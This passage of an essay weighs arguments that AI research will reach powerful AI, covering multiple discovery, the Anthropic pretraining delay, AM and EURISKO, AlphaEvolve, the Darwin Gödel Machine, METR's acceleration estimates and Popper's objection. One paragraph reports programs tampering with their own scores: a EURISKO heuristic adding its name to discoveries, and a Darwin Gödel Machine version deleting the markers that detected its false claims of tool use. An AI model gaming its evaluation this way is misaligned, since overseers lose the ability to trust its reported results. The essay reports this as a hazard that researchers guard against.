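If AI research has many independent routes to powerful AI, a bad heuristic will block only some of them. The history of invention gives some reason for hope, because people often invent the same thing separately. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922) listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. Robert Merton (1961) argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* that this is the normal pattern, and that many discoveries have only one discoverer because everyone else working on them stopped when they heard that someone had succeeded. If so, losing any one inventor usually does little more than delay a discovery.

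A forecast about a kind can be right even if the duplicates on such lists are, as critics complain, only loosely the same. Newton's and Leibniz's versions of calculus differed in notation and in much of their reasoning, but someone in 1660 who predicted a general method for calculating slopes and areas would have been right whichever man developed it first.

A more serious problem is that the lists contain only things that somebody found. In *Little Science, Big Science*, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price (1963) compared discoverers to a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples. By chance alone, two people will reach for the same apple in about 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15. These numbers are close to Merton's counts of 179 double, 51 triple and 17 quadruple discoveries. But about 368 of the apples are never picked. Duplicate discoveries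 can therefore be common even when more than a third of possible discoveries are missed.

The more people are searching, the less likely they are to miss an idea. If an average of *k* people try each idea, the chance that nobody tries a particular one is e^−k, which is 37% when *k* is one and 5% when *k* is three. AI research is crowded, so by this estimate the field should miss little. But the estimate assumes that researchers choose ideas independently and that every idea is within their reach.

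*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available computers and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Hooker's main example is the neural network. Consistent with Merton's pattern, several people independently invented backpropagation, a procedure for working out how to adjust a network's numbers, between the 1960s and the 1980s. But it did not transform the field until around 2012, when researchers ran large networks on more suitable hardware, graphics chips originally developed for video games.

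If computers had favoured other methods, one of those might have succeeded instead, but nobody has tested this, and success could have taken a long time. Hooker worries that chips increasingly suit today's methods, which makes it expensive to try anything very different. Laboratories that seem to be taking separate approaches may therefore share one weakness: if neural networks on such chips stopped improving, the field might need years to build the equipment for something else. Multiple discovery makes it less likely that powerful AI depends on one person's insight, but it is much weaker evidence that the field has an alternative ready.

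### What could stop the process

Chalmers divided defeaters into unfavourable circumstances, such as wars and shortages, and a lack of will, including deliberate prevention. He thought a lack of will was more likely. Events in late 2026 give some idea of what deliberate prevention might involve.

On 30 November Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He gave the main reasons as better protection against theft and better *alignment*, meaning that a model behaves as its makers intend, in a statement quoted at length in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had forced the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports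 that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). This wait directly, though only slightly, slows the loop that Good described.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may well decide which company is ahead. But if the others keep working, one of them will probably produce a system with much the same abilities at nearly the same time. A company therefore has far more control over when it finishes its own model than over when that kind of model appears.

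Stopping this kind of progress would take something that binds many developers at once, such as a law or a court order. Even an order that stopped every leading American company would leave Chinese companies free to continue, and according to Amodei's announcement, the Americans are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. The order might therefore delay progress by about a year, or longer if the Chinese companies depend on following the American ones.

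Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help create a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. They presumably asked a government because no company can slow the others down. Governments have the same problem with one another. When Chalmers discussed this at the West Point military academy, the consensus there was that the US would not prevent such research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to succeed first. An agreement among governments could change that, and nobody can rule one out.

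How long the process needs to run also matters. A ten-year halt would make a dated forecast wrong but not the claim that the result will come eventually, so only a permanent stop defeats the undated argument. But even a small yearly risk of a permanent stop adds up. If the risk is 1% a year, the process has a 90% chance of lasting ten years (0.99^10) and a 37% chance of lasting a hundred (0.99^100). Defending the argument by allowing centuries, as Chalmers does, therefore makes premise 3 easier to believe but premise 4 harder to believe.

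### If only some of the premises hold

Premise 3 needs the most evidence, and none of the four sources measures how fast design heuristics improve. Showing that they improve would not be enough, because the gains could shrink. Chalmers worries that a 10% gain in ability might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%. If research behaved like that and powerful AI required a 30% gain, researchers would keep making progress but never reach it. The philosopher Karl Popper raised a separate difficulty, that nobody can predict knowledge that people do not yet have.

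Without premise 3, the other premises give no forecast. They are that powerful AI is possible, that researchers learn from experience and that nobody is stopping them, and all three could be true of a field that is about to get stuck. If premise 2 fails, a blind search might still succeed, as evolution did, but on Shulman and Bostrom's figures it could need more computing than anyone can expect to have. If only premise 4 fails, the process would have produced powerful AI if somebody or something had not prevented it.

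If all four hold, powerful AI will arrive eventually, but the argument does not show when. A forecaster who expects it by 2035 must also estimate how quickly the search is improving and how far it still has to go.

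## Whether AI research keeps finding better ways to design AI

Premise 3 is that design heuristics will keep improving far enough for the search to reach powerful AI. Researchers have run small-scale tests of this since the 1970s. In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat presented AM, a program that used heuristics to look for new ideas in mathematics. When AM stalled, he built EURISKO, which also looked for new heuristics.

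### AM and EURISKO

AM started with 243 heuristics and about a hundred concepts from set theory, such as sets, lists and unions. As Lenat (1980) explains in *The Nature of Heuristics*, each concept had about twenty blanks to fill in, such as its examples, generalisations and conjectures, which gave AM some 2,000 small jobs. AM ranked the jobs by the reasons for doing them and took the top one. Then it collected the heuristics attached to the job's concept, or to any more general concept, and applied them. They might fill in the blank, define a new concept or add more jobs to the list.

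One heuristic was to take any operation on two things of the same kind and see what happens when the two are identical. This turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. Another heuristic was to study extreme cases. For divisors, that means numbers with very few of them, such as the primes, which have exactly two.

In its longest run, which took a couple of hours, AM defined several hundred concepts, about half of them reasonable. It got from sets to whole numbers and arithmetic, and came up with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Then it slowed down, because it was studying numbers with heuristics about sets, and it defined such things as numbers that are both odd and even. When Lenat added some concepts from plane geometry, AM soon got stuck there too because it lacked geometry heuristics.

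Lenat concluded that a search needs new heuristics when it enters a new field. He saw heuristics as a field like any other, so he expected a program to discover them much as his first program, AM, had discovered arithmetic. "Time after time, the results were terrible," he wrote in *EURISKO* (1983), his account of the second program.

Lenat eventually traced the trouble to the language used to store the programs' concepts and heuristics. AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp code and made new concepts by altering that code. Changing "set" to "list" in the definition of a set of sets, for example, gives a list of lists. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so small changes to short definitions often produced sensible mathematics. But as AM built concepts on top of concepts, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and blind changes to code that long rarely produce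 anything useful. Many heuristics were longer still. He got results only after breaking them into many small labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3.

With the new language, EURISKO could learn from its mistakes. In one case it changed an "and" to an "or" in the conditions of a successful heuristic. The new version seemed relevant much more often but was relevant no more often than the original. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, one of which was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It tried these rules cautiously, recorded how they did, and kept two.

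EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game in which players spend an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. It designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and proposed design rules based on the differences between winner and loser, which it tested on past battles and then on new ones. Most human players brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO won the 1981 US national tournament with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons.

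The organisers then changed the rules, which made many of EURISKO's designs illegal or useless. Most of its general heuristics still worked, including the heuristic that the best choice is usually close to an extreme but not at it. EURISKO used that heuristic to design an almost defenceless ship that filled a key role in its 1982 fleet, which also won. This is evidence that heuristics learned on one problem can speed up the search on another, although the second problem was a variation on the first.

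EURISKO had help from Lenat, who stepped in about every twelve hours during its 1,300 hours of running to delete heuristics he thought were bad and reward ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win. In mathematics, about 500 hours of running produced eleven valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat and two colleagues had also found that fewer than fifty general heuristics could replace AM's 243. Most of the narrower rules added nothing, which is discouraging for attempts to have a program make new heuristics by narrowing old ones.

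Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs, found another reason for the stall. Haase (1987) argues in *Discovery Systems* that a process of discovery has to be able to use its discoveries as material for more. AM had reached whole numbers by replacing every item in a list with the same symbol, so that any list of three things became T, T, T. Lenat, not AM, recognised these strings as numbers and named them "Numbers". The heuristic that produced them could recognise only a few kinds of similarity between lists, and a row of identical symbols gave it nothing more to work on, so AM used it only once.

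Other people can now check some of this. Lenat's files were password-protected until his death. According to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a user has since run EURISKO again with almost no changes.

AM and EURISKO suggest that heuristics can improve a search, and even produce better heuristics, but that the gains run out if the language for describing ideas stays fixed. Any language makes some ideas short to express and others long, and a search soon uses up the short ones. EURISKO could extend its language a little, but Lenat had spent years redesigning that language himself. AI researchers as a group are less confined because they can switch languages, as they did when they moved from hand-written rules to neural networks. So the fact that one program stalled is weak evidence that the whole field will.

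### Programs that search for AI designs

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google automated the design of neural networks. They used one network to generate designs for others, trained each design, and used its accuracy on images it had not seen as the reward for adjusting the first network. After 12,800 designs, the best had an error rate of 3.65% on a standard set of small images, close to the best that people had achieved. But people had chosen the parts that the search could combine. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search with a similar set of parts did about as well as leading search methods, so much of the success probably came from the choice of parts. Human researchers devised the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017.

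AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches over computer programs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that can score any version automatically. A language model receives some of the better versions so far and proposes changes. AlphaEvolve runs and scores the results, and promising versions become the starting points for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best comparable method, from 1969, needs 49. It also made one calculation used in training Gemini, the language model that AlphaEvolve relies on, 23% faster. That cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, because the calculation is a small part of training.

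AlphaEvolve largely avoids the problem that stopped AM. Lenat had to redesign his language until blind changes made sense in it. A language model has learned what sensible changes look like from an enormous amount of human code, so its changes aren't blind, and it can usefully alter programs far longer than half a page.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), whose creators include Jeff Clune, applies a similar loop to its own code. It starts with a coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The system picks an agent from its archive, has it rewrite its own code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. It keeps any version that still works, even a mediocre one, since that may lead to something better. The idea is that an agent that improves at programming also improves at reprogramming itself. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench,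 a benchmark of fixing faults in real software, rose from 20% to 50%. But people supplied the language model, the tests and the procedure for choosing from the archive, and none of these changed during the run.

People also have to keep these programs from tampering with their scores. One of EURISKO's heuristics quickly earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. Lenat had to put part of the code where the program could not alter it. Four decades later, the Darwin Gödel Machine's creators set it to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have used its tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect false claims. Searches like these work best where a computer can score the result easily and the program cannot change the score. Those conditions hold for a faster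 calculation, but much less for a promising research direction.

By late 2026, AI systems were doing much of this work as part of ordinary research. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems at Google DeepMind help to design networks, tune settings, generate training data and debug their successors. The loop in this case is the laboratory's whole research programme, which people still direct.

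### Whether ideas get harder to find

Early successes are poor evidence of later ones if the easiest improvements come first. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s.

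Thorstad's example closest to AI is computer chips, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied in 2020. A simple equation describes what they measured:

rate of progress = research effort × research productivity

Between 1971 and 2014, chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years. Research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, and the industry made up for this by increasing its research effort about eighteenfold. Capacity doubled 21 or 22 times over that period, so each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the one before.

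AI research might differ from chip research because its product can do some of the research. Suppose that each doubling of some measure of AI progress takes *h* times as much research as the last, and that after each doubling, better AI lets the field do *r* times as much research per year. If *T* is the time one doubling takes, then

next *T* = *T* × *h* / *r*

Suppose the first doubling takes a year and *h* is 1.5. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.25 times as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing but never stops. Five doublings take about 8 years and ten take about 33. If *r* is 1.8, each doubling takes five-sixths as long as the last. Five doublings take about 3.6 years, ten take about 5, and the equation allows infinitely many within 6 years.

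Nothing real grows to infinity, so the second case must break down at some point. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that growth of this kind in nature usually meets obstacles and flattens into an S-shaped curve long before it could become infinite. They add that nobody knows when AI research would flatten in this way. Thorstad gives a well-known example of extrapolating such growth too far. A 1960 model, based on the accelerating growth of the world's population, predicted an infinite population by 2026. The actual figure is a little over eight billion.

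Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this claim needs extraordinary evidence, which its defenders have not provided. But he grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, so someone can accept his whole argument and still believe premise 3. His point that ideas are getting harder to find is still relevant to that premise, because it implies that progress will slow unless research effort keeps growing.

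AI designs have improved steadily so far. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed to match a famous image-recognition system of 2012 has fallen by about two-thirds a year, mostly through many small improvements. A more recent estimate for modern systems puts the decline at an even faster rate. These figures show that researchers keep finding better designs, but not that they are getting better at searching for them. Spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the past decade, so AI may be following the same path as chips, where steady progress has depended on ever greater effort. Spending can't grow that fast for long, and if it slows, better AI will have to supply the extra effort needed to keep up the pace.

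### What the laboratories measured in 2026

The most quoted figures are weak evidence about the speed of research. In May 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software, as Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. But researchers also spend time waiting for experiments to run and deciding what to try. If writing code takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project will still take 70% as long, a speedup of about 1.4 times.

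Asking staff how much AI helps them isn't much better. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, criticised Anthropic's use of such a survey in a risk report, citing its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their effect.

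In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt. The company's internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

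Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, told the Financial Times in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Faisal reports that Kavukcuoglu credited it with better models and faster releases, but did not claim that the process ran by itself.

These two statements can both be true. If each improvement takes more research than the last, AI's help may be just enough to maintain the old pace, as hiring more engineers was in the chip industry. Self-improvement would then be a major factor in the gains, but the index would keep rising at the same rate. The release schedule is poor evidence either way. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks, but they offered different trade-offs between speed and depth rather than successive advances.

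The best evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI was adding about 0.7 years of progress, at the old rate, to each year.

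The 1.9 estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and automatic scoring makes improvement easiest on these tasks. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's reason, that the details could help its competitors. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at the time. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

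Still, METR was confident that the change was not due to faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation. It thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. In a companion review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's August risk report, METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already passed Anthropic's early warning threshold for such risks. Anthropic has probably sped up, and AI is probably part of the reason, but the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both very uncertain.

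### Continued progress and accelerating progress

Progress compounds if each improvement speeds up the next by more than growing difficulty slows it down, so that the rate of progress keeps rising. One faster year is not enough to show this, because AI coding tools might double the speed of research once and then improve no further. The rate would then jump and level off, or decline as ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's figures cover about one year and are consistent with both possibilities, while Google DeepMind's October figures show no jump. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, so the next round of measurements should be more informative.

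Premise 3 requires only that improvement continue, which has much better support. Researchers have found better designs year after year, they have changed languages when an old one ran out of better designs, and AI systems now do a real share of the searching. Nothing measured in 2026 suggests that the search is about to stall. Improvement would stop completely only in a harsher case than the fading one above, such as the one that worried Chalmers, where gains shrink so fast that their total never passes a fixed limit. Nobody has ruled out such a limit below powerful AI, but there is little sign of one so far.

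The difference between continuing and accelerating progress matters more the further away powerful AI is. If it is three doublings away, it arrives in just under four years in the fading case and two and a half in the compounding case. If it is twenty doublings away, it arrives in about 340 years in the fading case and less than six in the compounding case. With a 1% yearly risk of a permanent stop, the process would have only about a 3% chance of lasting 340 years.

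## The objection that future knowledge cannot be foreseen

A forecast that AI researchers will keep finding better methods is a forecast about knowledge that nobody has yet. Karl Popper argued that such forecasts are impossible, not just hard to get right. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws from which people can work out its future course. He regarded Marxism as a leading example. According to *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (2024), he wanted to discredit people who used such supposed laws to justify large-scale political action. He was not writing about AI, but the main product of AI research is new knowledge, so his argument should work here if it works anywhere.

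### Popper's five steps

Popper set out the argument in the book's preface:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history that makes predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicists are aiming at something impossible.

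Popper thought step 2 was the decisive one. If knowledge grows at all, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", since anyone who anticipated it would know it already. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post that quotes the preface, argues that if someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

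Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof. He later published one in *The Open Universe* (1982), meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, the predictor would have to do the work that leads to the result, so it would get the prediction no sooner than the result. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books, called this point reasonable. Popper also applied it to whole societies, holding that none can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains.

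Suppose the predictor is a pocket calculator and the result is 4,816 × 7,393. The calculator can determine what it will display only by multiplying. But anyone can tell without working out the product that it will be even, because 4,816 is even, and that it will have eight digits, because it lies between 4,000 × 7,000, which is 28 million, and 5,000 × 8,000, which is 40 million. So it is possible to know some things about a result before anyone has it.

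### What the steps establish

Step 1 is hard to dispute. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough 2021) gives antibiotics as an example. But the step applies to the future only if knowledge will keep growing and mattering, which is itself a broad prediction about future knowledge. Popper's argument therefore needs at least one forecast that a careless reading of step 2 would rule out.

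Step 2 is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody can state today what people will discover tomorrow, which is true. It could also mean that nobody can predict anything about future discoveries, but the calculator example shows that this doesn't follow from the first. The conclusion that history cannot be forecast at all requires the second meaning, and Popper's reason supports only the first.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* makes a similar criticism. It imagines a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. That reason is true by definition, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Popper likewise defines future knowledge as what we don't know now, which doesn't establish how much of what matters will be future knowledge. The article accepts that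 a great deal probably will be, but adds that we could still know some important things about the future.

Popper accepted that some kinds of prediction are possible. He wrote that economists, for example, can still predict that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions". He claimed to have refuted predictions about history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge might influence those events. This exception doesn't help AI forecasters much, because the growth of knowledge influences almost everything about AI.

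McDonough defends the argument in part. He thinks it defeats theories like Marx's, which claim to be scientific, but not Oswald Spengler's account of the decline of civilisations, which rests on intuition. One of his examples is Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would soon lead to mass starvation but couldn't have known what people would later learn about producing food. McDonough also points out that Marx's books were themselves new knowledge. Capitalists could read them, learn what was supposed to destroy capitalism, and act differently. A forecast of powerful AI could undermine itself in the same way if it persuaded governments to ban the research.

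Malthus went wrong because he left out new discoveries, so his example counts at least as much against people who expect AI research to get stuck. Someone who says that researchers will never overcome some obstacle is also predicting future knowledge. According to an essay in The Philosopher, Jonathan Swift mocked scientists in 1726 as naive inventors of useless contraptions. If nobody could predict anything about discoveries, a confident forecast that powerful AI will never arrive would be as unjustified as one that it will.

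### Predicting the wheel

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre develops an example that he credits to Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it in the future. MacIntyre argues that you have to say what an invention is in order to predict it, and that you can't say what something like the wheel is without inventing it.

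MacIntyre limits this objection to "radically new" concepts. People could imagine flying machines long before anyone built one because they already knew about birds and machines and only had to combine the two ideas. He also distinguishes rational prediction from lucky guessing. Jules Verne described future machines, but in MacIntyre's view Verne had no more rational basis for expecting them than a fortune-teller would.

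The weakest premise is that a forecaster has to describe the invention itself. The Stone Age forecaster could instead have predicted that someone would find a way to move heavy loads over land with much less effort than dragging them. The forecaster would then be describing a problem and what would count as solving it, without describing the wheel. This forecast would be less specific, since a sledge on rollers or a team of oxen might also fulfil it, but it would still be a real forecast, and it would have come true.

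Powerful AI looks more like the flying machine than the wheel, because the idea of a machine that does skilled intellectual work combines two things everyone already understands. MacIntyre combines them himself a few pages later, when he imagines computers that move about, exchange and reflect on information, and make decisions. He sees no reason why people should not build them one day, though he doesn't say how they would work. He uses them to argue that a machine could obey fixed laws in every detail and still be unable to predict its own discoveries.

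### Describing a discovery by what it does

Mathematicians often know what a proof would have to achieve before they have one. In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries always differ. One plan for proving that they are was to find a list of arrangements of countries such that every map contains at least one of them, but the smallest map needing five colours could contain none. This contradiction would show that no map needs five colours.

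Around 1950 the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch thought that a list of about 10,000 arrangements might be enough to prove the four-colour theorem. He knew what the list had to do and roughly how long it might be, but not which arrangements it would contain. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed such a proof with nearly 2,000 arrangements, which took a computer more than a thousand hours to check.

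MacIntyre denies that anyone could predict mathematics in this way. He relies on Alonzo Church, who proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every mathematical formula whether it has a proof. MacIntyre concludes that no program could pick out even some of the formulas that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. That doesn't follow, because a procedure that fails on some formulas can work on many others, and a forecaster can be right nine times in ten without a procedure that is never wrong. MacIntyre calls his conclusion a truth of logic, though he says later in the chapter that he isn't offering a proof.

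He also concedes that people can predict some things about society, including that a well-defined problem is likely to be solved sooner if more qualified scientists work on it. This is a prediction about the growth of knowledge, and one can make it without knowing the solution.

But being able to describe something doesn't make it likely. A perpetual motion machine is easy to describe by its function, and people worked on it for centuries, but it will never exist. So this reply to Popper and MacIntyre shows only that a forecast of powerful AI can make sense. Reasons to believe the forecast have to come from evidence, such as the existence of human brains and researchers' progress so far.

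### Trends and laws

Popper's second argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* treats as separate from the first, was that historicists confused trends with laws. A law holds wherever its conditions are met. For example, if a certain kind of thread can carry only one pound, any thread of that kind will break under two. A trend is a fact about what has happened over some period, and it can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change.

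Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Human society is none of these things, so Popper rejected eclipse prediction as a model for predicting revolutions. It would be just as poor a model for predicting AI research, which depends on money, chips, electricity and political permission.

The Stanford Encyclopedia goes further and states that neither conditional nor unconditional predictions can be based on trends. Popper's position seems milder. In passages quoted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, he wrote that "explained trends do exist" and that they last as long as certain conditions do. The mistake, in his view, is to treat a trend as if it had no conditions. For example, Marx saw a trend towards the accumulation of factories and machines, but Popper thought it would hardly continue in a rapidly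 shrinking population. He advised people to keep trying to imagine circumstances in which a trend would disappear.

Suppose a laboratory's training compute grows fourfold a year because its spending doubles and each dollar buys twice as many calculations as the year before. If both trends last five years, compute will grow 1,024-fold (4^5). If spending stops growing immediately but calculations per dollar keep doubling, compute will grow only 32-fold (2^5). A forecaster who knows what the growth depends on can calculate both numbers and watch the laboratory's budget to see which is more likely, whereas extending the past trend gives only the first.

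Popper allowed this kind of prediction, but it works less well for discoveries than for budgets, because a forecaster can't check a condition like "if researchers keep finding better methods" in advance as easily as next year's spending. Premise 3 of the argument for powerful AI contains such a condition. How often technology trends last is a statistical question that Popper's distinction can't settle.

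### Kinds that nobody can describe yet

The objection is harder to answer when a discovery makes possible a kind of thing that nobody could have described beforehand, even by its function. In 1850 chemists knew about uranium, but they believed, following John Dalton's atomic theory, that all atoms of an element are identical, so a factory for separating uranium from uranium would have made no sense to them. In the early twentieth century, scientists found that atoms of one element can differ in weight, and in 1913 Frederick Soddy named these varieties isotopes. By 1945 the United States had built enormous plants in Tennessee to separate the lighter uranium, which it needed for a bomb, from the heavier.

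Someone in 1850 could have predicted a bomb powerful enough to destroy a city, but they couldn't have predicted enrichment plants, or that inspecting them would be one of the best ways to stop such bombs from spreading. Similarly, people can describe an AI that does most intellectual work, but some of its abilities and faults, and some of the best ways to control it, may depend on ideas that nobody has yet.

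Hindsight makes it easy to underestimate how hard a discovery was to foresee. MacIntyre mentions a board game of the battle of Gettysburg that a moderately good player can win with the side that lost. The player wins because he knows how long the early stages will last, which units will turn up and where the fighting will end, not because he is a better general than Robert E. Lee. Lee didn't even know that he was about to fight at Gettysburg. People who look back at a discovery have the same advantage as the player, because they know which problem it solved and can describe that problem clearly.

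A forecast can also come true in a way that makes it useless. For centuries alchemists tried to turn lead into gold, and physicists can now do it. In 2025 researchers on the ALICE experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported that some lead nuclei in its collider had lost three protons each and become gold. The collider made about 29 trillionths of a gram of gold this way between 2015 and 2018, and each nucleus lasted a tiny fraction of a second. An alchemist who predicted that people would learn to turn lead into gold would have been right, but anyone who sold their gold because of that prediction, expecting the price to collapse, would have lost money.

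"Powerful AI" could fail in the same way. A system might match skilled people at most intellectual work but cost a hundred times as much as they do, so few employers would use it. A forecaster who expects AI to change the economy should therefore predict what the work will cost as well as whether a machine can do it.

Unknown kinds are also a problem for premise 3. Heesch could estimate how much work remained because he knew what form the proof would take. AI researchers have no agreed list of the discoveries they still need. They may lack something essential that nobody has the concepts to describe, as chemists in 1850 lacked the concept of an isotope. If so, a forecaster can't count how many discoveries remain or tell how close researchers are to making them. Popper's argument doesn't establish whether something essential is missing or whether present methods will be enough with more computing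 and many small improvements.

### Which forecasts about AI survive

Popper and MacIntyre do rule out some forecasts. Nobody can describe in detail how an undiscovered method will work. A forecaster can still predict that an existing method will succeed, as McCarthy did when he expected known search techniques and faster chips to win at chess. Nobody can list everything future AI will be able to do or every danger it will bring, because the list would have to include kinds of abilities and dangers that people can't yet describe. And nobody can know that a trend in AI will continue whatever happens.

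The objection does not rule out a forecast that AI will be able to do certain work by a certain date if research continues. People already understand the terms of such a forecast and will be able to check whether it came true. The forecaster can support it with evidence about how often researchers have solved similar problems and how many people are working on this one. The forecast should be a probability, and it should fall short of certainty because there may be an obstacle that nobody can yet describe. That possibility is an even better reason to doubt a precise date, since nobody can say how long an unknown discovery will take.

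## How unpredictable inventions add up to a steady trend

Popper accepted that a trend can last as long as the conditions behind it do, so anyone who relies on a trend in technology needs to know what those conditions are. This is difficult because the trend comes from inventions, most of which nobody can foresee. A simple model of trial and error shows how a series of lucky finds can make costs fall steadily, and what would make them fall irregularly.

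### Searching at random

In *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, Muth (1986) explained falling manufacturing costs as the result of random search among a fixed set of technical possibilities. In the simplest case, a product has one component, which initially costs 1. Each attempt to improve it draws a new cost at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The manufacturer adopts the new version only if it is cheaper.

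The cost after *t* attempts is therefore the lowest of *t* random numbers. On average, *t* random numbers divide the range from 0 to 1 into *t* + 1 equal gaps, and the lowest number comes at the end of the first gap:

expected cost after *t* attempts = 1 / (1 + *t*)

After 9 attempts the expected cost is a tenth of what it was at the start, and after 99 attempts it is a hundredth.

Nobody can predict which attempts will succeed. Attempt *t* succeeds only if it draws the lowest of the *t* numbers so far, and each of those numbers is equally likely to be the lowest, so its chance of success is 1/*t*. That is 10% for the tenth attempt and about 1% for the ninety-ninth. The chances for attempts 10 to 99 add up to about 2.3, so two or three successes among those ninety attempts typically account for the whole tenfold fall. All ninety fail if the lowest of the 99 numbers was drawn in the first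 nine attempts, which has a one in eleven chance of happening.

Progress slows because each improvement makes the next one less likely. If the component now costs 0.2, a new draw has a 20% chance of being cheaper, and a cheaper draw will on average cost half as much, 0.1. At 0.1, the chance of another improvement is only 10%. Each improvement roughly halves the cost and doubles the number of attempts needed for the next one. The result is a *power law*, in which multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor divides the cost by a fixed factor.

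### Many components

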